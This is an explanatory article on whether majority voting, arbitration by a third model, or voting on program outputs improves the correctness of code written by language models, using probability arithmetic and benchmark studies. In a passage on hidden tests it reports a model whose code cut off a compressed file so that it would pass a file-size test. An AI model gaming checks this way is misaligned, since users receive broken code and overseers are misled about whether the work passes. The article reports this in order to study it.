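# Whether majority voting or third-model arbitration among language models improves code correctness

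## The decision to be made and how correctness is measured

A language model is a computer system, trained on large amounts of text, that writes text or program code in response to a written request. Developers often use several models on the same piece of code. One model, the generator, writes the program. A reviewer, which can be the same model or another, reads the program and reports faults or judges it correct or incorrect. When models disagree, majority voting selects the program, output or judgement that the most models support. Third-model arbitration instead gives the disagreement to a further model, the arbiter, which reads both sides and decides.

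Suppose a user asks for a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. The generator's program sorts the list and returns the element halfway along, which is the middle element if the length is odd. For [1, 3, 5, 7], it returns 5, the upper of the two middle elements. The reviewer objects that the median of an even-length list is the mean of the two middle elements, here 4. The generator replies that a median should be a number that occurs in the list, and does not change the code.

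Each side's answer follows an established convention. Python's standard library has three functions for computing a median. According to the Python documentation's *statistics* page, for this list `median` returns 4.0, `median_low` returns 3 and `median_high` returns 5. The generator's code correctly implements `median_high`, so whether it is wrong depends on the specification, meaning what the user asked for.

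The task is item 47 of OpenAI's HumanEval, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method). The written request is "Return median of elements in the list l", followed by two examples. Five tests hidden from the generator then check the program. The upper-middle version passes the three that use odd-length lists and fails the other two, so the reviewer is right under this benchmark. However, the request's second example gives the wrong median for [-10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20]. It gives 15.0, which fits no usual convention, while the hidden test's expected answer is 8.0, the correct average of the two middle values, 6 and 10. A reviewer that held programs strictly to the printed example would therefore reject a correct program.

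Every workflow in which one model reviews another's code has a rule for settling disagreements, even if it is unstated. If the generator may ignore objections, the generator's version stands; if it must revise after every objection, the reviewer's objections prevail. A vote or an arbiter replaces that default. Neither supplies missing information about what the user wanted, and several models can misinterpret a request in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence of correctness than it looks.

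### Four places to combine models

Experiments on "voting" or "multi-agent" coding combine models at quite different points:

| Where models combine | What they supply | What comes out | In the median case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among candidate programs | Several programs for one task | One program | Five drafts exist and a selection rule keeps one |
| Voting on each output at run time | Several programs, all of which stay in service | One output per input | Three versions run on every list and the majority value goes to the user |
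| Voting on a verdict | Several judgements of one program | Accept or reject | Five reviewers vote on the upper-middle version |
| Arbitrating a dispute over a review | An objection and a defence | A ruling on whether to revise | An arbiter reads the exchange and rules for 5 or for 4 |

A good result at one of these points is weak evidence about the others. A rule that chooses among candidate programs can return only one of them, so if all five drafts are wrong, the choice is wrong. Voting at run time can give correct output even when every program has a bug. Three versions may each fail on a different kind of list, and on any list where only one fails, the other two outvote it. A panel that votes on a verdict writes no code, so a correct rejection leaves the user without a program until a model writes a better one. Similarly, when an arbiter upholds an objection, the generator still has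 to make the repair.

The evidence also differs. Candidate programs and run-time versions can be compared by their behavior on real inputs, but verdicts and rulings are opinions about code unless the reviewer or arbiter also runs it.

### How tests score a program

Most of the experiments score a program by running it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021), which introduced HumanEval, counts a program as correct if it passes a set of unit tests. Each test calls the code with a given input and compares the result with the expected one. The simplest score is pass@1, the share of tasks that the model solves in a single attempt.

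The same paper defines pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes. To estimate it, the researchers drew n programs per task (200 in their case), counted the c that passed, and averaged this quantity over the tasks:

$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the probability that k programs picked at random from the n are all incorrect. If 3 of 10 programs pass, pass@1 is 0.3 and pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92.

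The selection ceiling is the share of tasks for which at least one candidate program is correct, and no rule that picks one of the candidates can exceed it. For k samples from one model, the ceiling is pass@k, and picking at random scores pass@1 on average. A rule without access to the hidden tests scores between the two, though a bad rule can score below random. The ceiling can be high even when correct programs are rare. Chen and colleagues show one HumanEval problem on which a single sample from their model passed with probability 0.005. A hundred independent samples would include a correct program about 39% of the time, usually among 99 wrong ones.

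Four benchmarks recur in the experiments:

- HumanEval has 164 hand-written Python problems. Each gives the function's name and inputs and a short description, 231 characters on average according to *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026).
- LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming competitions and adds new ones over time, so that researchers can test models on problems too recent for their training data. It has tests but no reference solutions.
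- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects. The model must change an existing codebase. One set of tests checks that the change resolves the issue, and another that it breaks nothing else.
- Defects4J has 835 bugs from large open-source Java projects, and the task is to repair them.

Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025), in *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, measured how much the upper limit on solved tasks rises when the candidates come from different models. They generated ten programs per task from each of ten fairly small open models. On 525 Defects4J bugs, the best single model solved 112, while at least one of the ten models solved 205. On 454 LiveCodeBench problems, the figures were 155 and 185. The researchers call a program that passes its tests "plausible" rather than "correct", which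 is a sensible practice in program repair. They also counted a task as solved if any of ten selected programs passed, which is easier than choosing the one correct program.

### What hidden tests miss

Tests check only the inputs their writers thought of. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and *Towards Understanding the Characteristics of Code Generation Errors* (2024) reports 19 wrong programs that passed all their tests. One failed only when the input x was 0, returning an empty string instead of "0". The description matches HumanEval's base-conversion task, whose reference solution makes the same mistake. An extended version, HumanEval+, adds about 764 tests per problem, according to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026).

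Tests miss more when tasks are larger. In *TESTJACK*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) audited 4,487 attempts by recent models that had passed the official tests of five benchmarks. For each attempt, a model wrote new tests from the task description, kept those that the reference solution passed, and ran them on the attempt. A second model then judged whether each failed test checked something the description required. By this standard, 34.4% of the attempts broke a requirement. In one, the code cut off the end of a compressed file to pass a test comparing file sizes, which made the file invalid.

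The 34.4% comes mostly from one benchmark, DeepSWE, which has long tasks and a high failure rate. On SWE-bench Verified the figure was 7.6%, which lowers the pass rate from 80.5% to 74.4%. The failing runs are solid evidence of how the programs behave, but the judgment that each failure matters depends on a model's interpretation of the task.

Tests also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. The engineers found material flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentions, and others checked features that the description leaves out. The audited tasks were chosen for their difficulty, but the flawed ones alone make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.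 OpenAI also found that every frontier model it probed could reproduce some original fixes or task texts from memory, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

Flawed tests matter less for comparing two methods on the same tasks than for absolute scores, as long as they affect both methods equally, which is not guaranteed. If a reviewer catches the truncated file and the generator replaces it with a complete one, the code improves but the score does not change.

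### What to compare against

An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, or several samples from one model. An ensemble can easily look good when compared with a weak baseline.

A combination of models has to be compared with its best single member, since that is the model a sensible user would otherwise choose. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues tried all 45 pairs of their ten models, with each model in a pair contributing equally to the ten selected programs. On Defects4J, 17 of the pairs solved fewer bugs than their better member did alone. The worst pair joined a model that solved 42 bugs with one that solved 112, and together they solved 97. That is 15 fewer than the better model solved alone, though 20 more than the average of the two, 77. Other pairs solved more bugs than their better member, one by 22.

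The ensemble's best model should also get as many attempts as the whole ensemble, because extra attempts alone raise the chance that at least one program is correct. Three programs from three models should therefore be compared with three programs from the best model, under the same selection rule. Using the best model's pass@3 instead would be unfair to the ensemble, because that score assumes perfect selection. The rise from 112 to 205 bugs comes from an unequal comparison, with ten programs from the best model against a hundred from all ten models. Some of the difference surely comes from the variety of models, but these figures don't show how much.

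The remaining condition is how much computation each method uses, since reviewing and arbitrating take computation that could have gone into more drafts. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) tested a loop in which a reviewer reads the generator's work and a critic challenges the review before the generator edits. On SWE-bench Verified, the loop raised the pass rate from 71.6% to 75.2%, a net gain of 18 tasks out of 500, but used about 4.5 times as many tokens (the word fragments by which providers meter usage). The experiment did not test using the same number of tokens to generate extra drafts and choose among them by a rule, so it shows that the loop beats a single attempt but not whether it is the best use of the money.

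### Finding faults and fixing code

A reviewer can correctly identify a fault without improving the code's measured correctness. For example, the upper-middle median function crashes on an empty list, as does HumanEval's reference solution, but no hidden test covers this case, so fixing it would not change the score. When a test does cover the fault, the score improves only if the generator accepts the objection and fixes the fault without breaking something else.

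Qiu and Gill measured both code correctness and review quality, and got opposite rankings. On 105 LiveCodeBench tasks, their loop had the highest pass rate of six methods, 87% against 77% for the generator alone. They then graded reviews of 100 real code changes, using a model to match each comment against what human reviewers had written. The same loop came last of four methods, with an F1 score (a combined measure of how many comments were apt and how many human concerns they covered) of 0.457 against roughly 0.50 for the others. The reversal is only suggestive, because the two experiments used different tasks and the second score depends on how a model matched the comments, but it is enough to rule out treating a review score as a prediction of whether code will work.

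In one of their SWE-bench Verified cases, a reasonable-sounding concern made the code worse. The task was to add one option to a function that writes tables. Working alone, the model wrote a 24-line patch that passed the hidden tests. In the loop, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately, and the critic did not reject the question. The generator then removed an existing setting and added a new reading function that the task had not requested, and this longer patch failed.

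## What voting and arbitration can add, in arithmetic

How much a vote or an arbiter improves on a single model depends mainly on how often each model is right and how often the models are wrong on the same cases. Elementary probability is enough to calculate both effects.

### Three independent verdicts

Suppose three reviewers each judge a program correct or incorrect, and each is right with probability p. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one reviewer makes a mistake by another no more likely. All three are right with probability p³. Two are right and one wrong with probability 3p²(1 − p), since any of the three can be the one that errs. The majority is right in both situations, so its accuracy is

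$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p) = 3p^2 - 2p^3$$

At p = 0.8 this gives 0.896, which roughly halves the error rate. At p = 0.4 it gives 0.352, so on cases this hard a vote does worse than one reviewer. The break-even point is p = 0.5. *Voting for Image Scoring and Assessment (VISA)* (Gottlieb and Hussain, 2015), a paper on how doctors should score medical images, tabulates the gain for a range of accuracies. The gain is largest, at 8 to 10 percentage points, for readers who are right 70% to 80% of the time. At 95% accuracy it is only about 4 points, but that removes most of the errors.

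The general result is Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), it assumes that voters are independent and share the same probability of being right, which is above one half. The majority's accuracy then rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. If each voter is right with probability 0.8, a majority of five voters has an accuracy of 0.942, and a majority of seven has 0.967. If each voter's probability is below one half, adding voters drives the majority's accuracy toward zero.

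A single accuracy figure can hide the fact that voting improves decisions on correct programs while worsening decisions on incorrect ones. For example, a lenient reviewer might accept 90% of correct programs but reject only 40% of incorrect ones. If three such reviewers judge independently, their majority vote accepts 97.2% of correct programs but rejects only 35.2% of incorrect ones, which makes the panel more lenient toward bad code than any one reviewer.

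Voting also helps less when programs differ in difficulty. Suppose each reviewer is right 80% of the time on half the programs and 40% of the time on the other half. Applying the formula to the 60% average gives 64.8% for a majority of three, but applying it to each half separately gives 62.4% overall. Five reviewers reach 63.0%. Accuracy falls as more are added, and a very large panel is right only about half the time, because its majority is right on nearly all the easy programs and wrong on nearly all the hard ones.

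Reviewers also differ in accuracy. If three reviewers have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, their majority vote is right with probability 0.792, well below the best reviewer's 0.9. The two weaker reviewers outvote the best one correctly in 3.6% of cases (0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6) and wrongly in 14.4% (0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4).

### Calling a third model only after a disagreement

Arbitration looks like a different procedure from voting, but in its simplest form it gives the same answers. Let reviewers A and B judge every program, and call C only when they disagree. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, A and B are both right in 64% of cases and disagree in 32%. In a disagreement over a yes/no verdict one of them must be right, and C picks the right side 80% of the time:

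$$0.64 + 0.32 \times 0.8 = 0.896$$

Calling C only when A and B disagree gives the same verdict as the three-way vote on every program, whether or not the errors are independent. If A and B agree, they already form a majority of three, and if they disagree, C's verdict decides the majority. This takes an average of 2.32 reviews per program instead of 3. Gottlieb and Hussain recommend the scheme for medical images under the name "2 + 1". They took it from COSMOS, a NASA operating system for computers in space, which could leave one of three computers idle unless the other two disagreed.

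The match holds only if C judges blind, giving the verdict it would have given without seeing what A and B concluded. Most arbiters in coding workflows do see those conclusions, because they read the objection and the defence. If the arbiter is right in a fraction q of disputed cases, the whole procedure is right with probability 0.64 + 0.32q. A perfect arbiter brings this to 0.96, and one that chooses at random leaves it at 0.80, the same as A alone. An arbiter that is right in fewer than half the disputes makes the procedure less accurate than A alone. Disputed cases are probably harder than average, so a model's overall accuracy is likely to overestimate q.

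The other 4% are cases where A and B make the same mistake. Even a perfect arbiter can't correct these, because it only receives cases where A and B disagree. If C judges blind and is right more than about 94% of the time, using C alone on every case is more accurate than using it as an arbiter, because C would correct some of these shared mistakes.

### When errors have a common cause

Reviewers can make the same mistakes without communicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists shared evidence, shared methods and shared surroundings as causes of correlated votes among people. For language models, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) lists overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts. An ambiguous specification or a misleading comment in the code could also lead several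 models to the same mistake.

Suppose that in half the cases something leads all three reviewers to the same answer, which is right 80% of the time. In the other half they judge independently, as before. Each reviewer is still right 80% of the time overall, so testing them individually would show no change.

| | All cases independent | Half the cases shared |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 51.2% | 65.6% |
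| Two right, one wrong | 38.4% | 19.2% |
| One right, two wrong | 9.6% | 4.8% |
| All three wrong | 0.8% | 10.4% |
| Majority right | 89.6% | 84.8% |
| Chance that a unanimous verdict is wrong | 1.5% | 13.7% |

The vote loses half its advantage over a single reviewer, and the reliability of unanimous verdicts changes even more. Unanimous verdicts rise from 52% of cases to 76%, and each is about nine times as likely to be wrong. The panel's agreement looks like strong evidence but comes largely from one shared cause. Balasubramanian and colleagues warn that methods that treat dependent judges as independent can produce "confidently incorrect predictions." *Minority Sentinel* (2026) cites a proof by Estornell and Liu that highly correlated errors can make majority voting lock in wrong answers.

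Arbitration also helps less, because A and B now agree on a wrong verdict in 12% of cases instead of 4%, so even a perfect arbiter cannot bring accuracy above 88%. Disputes also fall from 32% of cases to 16%, which someone watching the workflow might mistake for an improvement in the code or the reviewers.

### How many votes a panel is worth

A standard way to express this loss is the effective number of votes. Let ρ be the correlation between two voters' records of being right or wrong, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they always err together. With n voters, the share of correct votes varies from case to case with variance

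$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl(1+(n-1)\rho\bigr)$$

For independent voters the second factor is 1. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, asks how many independent voters would produce the same variance, and the answer is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

In the example above, ρ is 0.5, so the three reviewers are worth 1.5 votes. Adding more reviewers can never raise that number above 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

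*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, which is a language task, not code review. The average correlation between pairs was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. All nine agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges.

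The formula assumes that voters are about equally accurate and that every pair is about equally correlated. Kohli checked the second assumption with a method that does not need it and got nearly the same number. A more serious limitation is that the formula matches the spread of the votes, not the accuracy of the majority. In the common-cause example, a very large panel has an effective number of 2 votes. Two independent reviewers, with a coin toss to break ties, would be right 80% of the time, but the large panel is right 90% of the time because it gets every case in the independent half right and 80% of those in the shared half. The effective number helps detect redundant reviewers, but putting it back into the majority formula can give the wrong accuracy.

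Aksu proves that, as voters are added, the error rate of a yes/no vote approaches the frequency of cases in which shared circumstances make the typical voter more likely to be wrong than right. In the example, these are the 10% of cases in which the shared answer is wrong. A shared difficulty that lowers every voter's accuracy from 0.8 to 0.6 can be overcome with more votes, but if it lowers accuracy to 0.4, more votes make a wrong majority more likely.

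Real causes of error are rarely all-or-nothing. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, therefore treat each verdict as resting on a hidden score with a shared part and a private part, both normally distributed. If r is the correlation between two voters' scores, and p is above one half, the error that remains with infinitely many voters is

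$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{r}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The r here is on a different scale from ρ, and the two are not interchangeable. For p = 0.8 and r = 0.6, the remaining error is about 14%, compared with 20% for one reviewer. That value of r is realistic, since Li and Hai measured averages close to 0.6 between open models from different families on four tasks, one of which was code review.

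### More than two possible answers

Reviewers who are wrong on a yes/no question all give the same answer, but wrong votes can split when many answers are possible, as when several programs each return a number. The answer with the most votes (a plurality) then wins, even if it has less than half of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a 2001 theorem by List and Goodin for this case. If voters are independent and alike, and each is more likely to give the correct answer than any particular wrong one, a large enough group will almost surely choose correctly.

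In the earlier example of the median of [1, 3, 5, 7], suppose each program has a 40% chance of returning the conventional answer, 4. If the faulty programs all return different values, a vote among three programs picks 4 with probability 0.496, counting a random choice when all three differ. This probability approaches 1 as more programs vote. If every faulty program instead returns the upper middle element, 5, a vote among three is right with probability 0.352, and adding programs lowers that probability. The individual programs are equally accurate in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from whether the faulty programs return the same answer. In Aksu's bound, halving the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival quadruples the number of votes needed for the same reliability.

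*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) simulated four independent voters with accuracies of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 whose errors were spread evenly over the wrong options. With two options, an equally weighted vote was right 85.1% of the time, less than the best voter's 90%. With ten options, it was right 95.5% of the time. The paper also tested four real models on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. On the questions where at least two models chose the same wrong option, the vote was right only 17.2% of the time. Selecting those questions guarantees a low score, but they are also where a user would most need the vote to work.

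A blind third model, C, is also less likely to settle a disagreement when A and B return different numbers, because both may be wrong and C may return a third number. Gottlieb and Hussain send cases with three different scores to a special procedure.

### Weighting the votes

Majority voting gives every voter the same weight, even when some are known to be more accurate. For independent voters and a yes/no question, the most accurate rule gives a voter with accuracy p a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), as *Towards Group Learning* (2022) explains. A reviewer with accuracy 0.9 gets a weight of 2.20, and one with 0.6 gets 0.41. In the earlier panel of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the two weaker reviewers together have less weight than the strong one, so this rule always follows the strong one, and the panel's accuracy is 0.9 instead of 0.792.

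Ai and colleagues extend the rule to K possible answers, with weights of log((K − 1)p/(1 − p)), and call it Optimal Weight. They show that it beats the best single voter unless that voter's weight is at least as large as all the others' combined. If two voters are each right with probability 0.6, a third with a probability above about 0.69 should decide alone. If four voters have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the three weaker ones can jointly overrule the strongest, and the weighted vote is right with probability 0.912, slightly above the best voter's 0.9.

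Optimal Weight requires knowing each voter's true accuracy. Measuring this for code reviewers requires a collection of programs already known to be correct or incorrect, and similar to the ones under review. Inverse Surprising Popularity, the other rule that Ai and colleagues propose, needs no known answers. It uses only how often each pair of models gives each combination of answers across a batch of questions. The rule subtracts an expected count from each option's vote count. It computes the expected count from how the models tend to answer when the others give answers different from their current ones.

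With two options, this is a weighted vote in which each model's weight is proportional to its average rate of agreement with the others. In one of the paper's examples, two models are always right and two guess at random. When the vote splits two against two, an equal vote breaks the tie at random, but the new rule picks the accurate pair's answer, because those two always agree with each other, while each guesser agrees with any other model only half the time.

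Agreement is a good proxy for accuracy only if models rarely make the same errors. Suppose two near-identical models always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time, while a third, independent model is right 90% of the time. Each of the first two agrees with the third 66% of the time, so Inverse Surprising Popularity gives the first two larger weights, and the panel is right 70% of the time. Optimal Weight with the true accuracies would choose the third model's answer. But when the true accuracies are unavailable, Ai and colleagues estimate them from the same agreement data, and in this example their estimates would rank the best model last.

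Their main proofs rule out the problem by assuming that the models' answers are independent given the correct answer. An appendix relaxes this assumption to let some questions be harder for every model, but still requires that no question make a particular wrong answer more likely than the right one.

The measured gains are small, and none of the experiments involved code. With four strong models, replacing an equal vote with Optimal Weight, using estimated accuracies, raised accuracy from 72.2% to 73.7% on judging which of two responses people prefer, and from 89.3% to 90.4% on MMLU, where the best single model scored 91.0%. On the MMLU questions with a shared wrong answer, Optimal Weight raised accuracy from 17.2% to 24.8%, while Inverse Surprising Popularity alone reached 18.7%.

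Weights can also account for correlation. Two exact copies of a model, for example, should share one vote. Balasubramanian and colleagues show that a weighted vote with suitably adjusted weights remains optimal in their model if the dependence between judges is the same whichever answer is correct. If the dependence differs, for instance because reviewers' votes are more strongly correlated on incorrect programs when the same flaw influences them, the pattern of agreement is also evidence, and the best rule has to consider pairs of votes as well as individual ones.

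Such rules require estimating more quantities, since nine judges already form 36 pairs. Kohli found that one correlation-based weighting closed about a fifth of the gap between the panel and independent voting on one task, but did worse than a plain majority on another. Simpler weightings closed at most 11% of the gap, even when Kohli used known answers to set the weights. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence items, which left no correct vote for any weighting to favor.

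## Voting among programs by comparing their outputs

Votes are harder to count on programs than on multiple-choice questions because programs that do the same thing usually look different. One median function might sort the list and average the two middle elements, another might call Python's `median`, and a third might remove the largest and smallest elements until one or two are left. All three are correct, but a vote on their text would count them as three different answers. Measuring how similar the texts are doesn't solve the problem. Ravuri (2025) points out in *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in Code Generation with Functional Clustering* that changing `<` to `≤` barely alters a program's text but can make the program wrong.

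In *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) removed superficial differences in text by renaming variables consistently and stripping out descriptions, then grouped programs by the structure that remained. On HumanEval+, picking from the largest group solved 95.7%, 94.5% and 90.9% of tasks with three Gemini models. Taking the first program with valid syntax solved 97.0%, 96.3% and 90.9%, so the vote on structure added nothing. The best vote on outputs solved 98.8%, 96.3% and 92.7%.

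### Functional majority voting

Voting on outputs means running the programs. Launer, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Majority Voting for Code Generation*, call their version functional majority voting. It has five steps:

1. Sample N candidate programs from the generator.
2. Run every program on the same K inputs and record the outputs. Nobody needs to know the correct outputs.
3. Discard any program that crashes, runs out of time or returns an invalid format on any input.
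4. Give each remaining program one point for every input on which its output equals that of another remaining program.
5. Return the program with the most points.

If $o_{i,k}$ is the output of program $c_i$ on input k, the score in step 4 is

$$S(c_i) = \sum_{j \neq i} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}(o_{i,k} = o_{j,k})$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise.

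Suppose a model writes five median programs, two of them correct under the usual convention, and the three inputs are [5], [1, 3] and [4, 1, 3]. All five programs handle lists of odd length, but three of them go wrong on [1, 3], each in its own way:

| Program | [5] | [1, 3] | [4, 1, 3] | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| B, correct | 5 | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| C, takes the upper middle element | 5 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
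| D, takes the lower middle element | 5 | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| E, returns 0 for lists of even length | 5 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

Every program gets four points on [5] and four on [4, 1, 3]. On [1, 3], A and B each get one point for matching each other and the rest get none, so a correct program wins 9 to 8 even though most of the programs are wrong. If D and E also took the upper middle element, C, D and E would each get two points on [1, 3], and a wrong program would win 10 to 9. The result depends on whether the wrong programs make the same mistake, as in the earlier arithmetic for votes with many possible answers.

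The inputs matter as much as the programs. Without [1, 3], all five programs score 8 and the choice is random.

Launer and colleagues give points for partial agreement because a stricter rule, which requires two programs to match on every input, splits the vote among good programs that differ on one odd case. But partial credit can favor a program that agrees partly with both correct and incorrect programs. Suppose that on two contested inputs, two programs are right on both, two make the same mistakes on both, and a fifth is right on the first but makes the shared mistake on the second. The fifth scores 4 and each of the others scores 3, so the vote picks the fifth program despite its mistake on the second input.

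### Results on LiveCodeBench

Launer and colleagues tested the method on version 6 of LiveCodeBench with 64 samples per task. A single program from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, was correct 30.8% of the time on average. Voting raised this to 41.2%. The selection ceiling was 48.9%, so voting gained 10.4 of the 18.1 available points, or 57%. The 57% is approximate because the voting score has a standard error of about 4 points.

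They also compared the vote with two other ways of choosing among the same number of samples. Semantic voting converts each response into a vector with a text-embedding model, without running the code, and picks the response closest on average to the others. (Jiang, Yi and Zhu's paper of the same name describes a different method, which does run the code.) GenCluster groups programs by their outputs and then has a language model judge a tournament between the groups. With the "thinking" version of the same Qwen model, a single sample scored 37.7%, semantic voting 48.1% and GenCluster 52.7%. Across the models tested, functional majority voting scored higher than semantic voting and about the same as GenCluster or better. The tournament therefore required extra model calls without a clear gain over counting matching outputs.

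The experiment took its inputs from the benchmark's own tests. This isolated the voting rule from the quality of the inputs, but it also meant that the programs were compared on every input later used to judge their correctness. A developer wouldn't have those inputs, so the gain in practice is probably smaller. All 64 programs also came from one model, so the experiment provides no evidence about voting among different models.

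Launer and colleagues then used the vote to train the model, rewarding programs whose outputs matched the consensus. In their four training runs on the full benchmark, the single-attempt score rose from 30.8% to between 34.4% and 36.9%. The ceiling fell from 48.9% to between 44.2% and 46.6%, and voting with the trained models scored slightly lower than before, at 38.9% to 40.5%. The model had learned to produce in one attempt some of the programs that previously had to be selected by voting, but it solved no more tasks overall.

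Similar training had produced much larger gains in mathematics. Launer and colleagues attribute the difference to their models often agreeing on wrong programs. Training rewards answers that match the consensus, so a mistake shared by many programs becomes more common. A wrong consensus does limited damage when the wrong answers differ, because few others match it and earn a reward.

### Where the inputs come from

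Comparing programs by their outputs predates these experiments. DeepMind's *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes a system that reached roughly the level of the median competitor in programming contests by generating a very large number of programs, then filtering and clustering them. According to the review *From Provable Correctness to Probabilistic Generation* (2025), it sampled millions of programs per problem and grouped those that survived filtering by their behavior on new, model-written inputs.

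In *Natural Language to Code Translation with Execution* (2022), Shi, Fried and colleagues chose the program whose results matched those of the most other programs. Two programs matched only if they agreed on every input, and a program that crashed matched no other program, including others that crashed. The main experiments used only one input per task. On Spider, a benchmark of database queries, accuracy rose from 48.5% with a single sample to 63.6% when selecting from 25.

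When no inputs are available, a model has to write them, and the rule that discards crashing programs can then discard correct ones. For example, a model asked for varied inputs to a median function may well include an empty list. Python's `median` raises an error on an empty list, so a correct program that calls it would be discarded. If every program raises an error on at least one input, no candidates remain.

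Jiang and colleagues measured the effect with three Gemini models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, on HumanEval+ and on MBPP+, an extended version of another benchmark of short Python problems. They sampled 50 programs per task and ran them on up to 50 model-written inputs. A rule that discarded every program that failed on any input, and then took the largest group with identical outputs, solved 39% to 77% of tasks. Rules that instead treated the type of error as an output solved 91% to 99%. One of these rules uses the same sum as Launer and colleagues' formula but discards nothing.

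The large gap mostly reflects how poorly the discard rule works with imperfect inputs. A more useful baseline is the first program with valid syntax, which requires no vote. Jiang and colleagues' rule scored between 1.9 points below and 1.8 points above that baseline, depending on the model and benchmark. On MBPP+, one of the Gemini models scored 95.2% when it wrote a single program by always choosing the most likely next token, while voting among its 50 more varied samples scored about 91% to 92% at two of the three effort levels. These models already solve nearly all such tasks, and on a typical task 38 to 48 of the 50 programs behaved identically, so voting has little room to improve the results.

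The quality of the inputs made more difference than the voting rule. With one Gemini model on HumanEval+, three ways of counting agreement gave results within 1.4 points of one another for any given set of inputs. Changing the inputs had a larger effect:

| Source of inputs | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Only the examples in the task description | 86–87% |
| Random values of the right type | 89% |
| Values written directly by a model | 94–96% |
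| A model lists categories of input, then writes values for each | 97–98% |

A category might be "an empty list" or "a sorted list with duplicates". For a median function, a category for even-length lists would ensure that the vote included an input such as [1, 3]. In a separate test, a few well-chosen inputs worked nearly as well as many. Five gave 95.1%, ten gave 96.3%, and thirty or more gave 97.0%.

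Random inputs are less efficient because two programs may differ only in rare cases. If their outputs differ on a fraction δ of inputs, the probability that m random inputs all miss the difference is $(1-\delta)^m$, a formula Ravuri also uses. If they differ on 1% of inputs, 100 random inputs miss the difference 37% of the time.

Another approach is to search for inputs that make the programs give different outputs. Cho, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning*, did this with symbolic execution, which represents inputs as unknowns and solves for values that would make two programs behave differently. On one LiveCodeBench task, ten programs all passed the public examples, but the search found that the input [0, 0, −1] made one return 0 and another return 1. The largest group contained seven programs, all correct. The search has a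 time limit, and programs it hasn't separated by then count as equivalent, so it can miss rare differences.

### Tests that include expected outputs

A model can write complete tests, with an expected output for each input. These tests add evidence about which behavior is correct, but they can also be wrong. In *CodeT*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) had one model write both programs and tests. CodeT groups programs that pass exactly the same tests, then multiplies the number of programs in each group by the number of tests they pass. In the paper's example, where the task is to square a number, two programs that pass the same three tests score 6 and one program that passes four tests scores 4, so CodeT returns a program from the pair.

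The score can overturn a wrong majority, which a vote on outputs alone can't do. In the earlier example, three median programs take the upper middle element and two are correct. If the model writes a correct test for each of the three inputs, the correct pair passes all three and scores 6, while the wrong trio passes two and also scores 6. One more correct test on an even-length list gives the correct pair a win, 8 to 6. But if the model believes that the median of [1, 3] is 3 and writes that into one of the original three tests, the wrong trio wins 9 to 4. Its lead grows from one point in the vote on outputs to five because the same misunderstanding has influenced both the programs and the tests.

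CodeT also loses information because it records only whether a program passed each test, so programs that fail the same tests with different outputs land in the same group. In the first median example, where the three wrong programs returned 3, 1 and 0, three correct tests would leave the correct and wrong groups tied at a score of 6, while the vote on outputs picks a correct program.

CodeT raised accuracy on HumanEval from 47.0% to 65.8% with the strongest model in the original experiments, an early OpenAI code model. Clustering programs by their outputs, as AlphaCode does, reached 55.1% on the same inputs. Perfect selection from the 100 programs would have reached 92.1%. CodeT assumes that the model samples programs and tests independently and that two wrong programs rarely pass the same set of tests by chance. Launer and colleagues' training results are evidence against relying on the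 second assumption.

Model-written tests are often wrong. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic-Static Synergistic Selection Method for Candidate Code Solutions with Generated Test Cases*, checked tests that five older code models had written for HumanEval and found that only 33% to 49% were semantically correct. The tests ran about 86% to 90% of the lines in the candidate programs but only 60% to 63% of the branches, the alternative paths a program takes depending on its input. Current models surely write better tests, but these flaws help explain why some selection rules fail.

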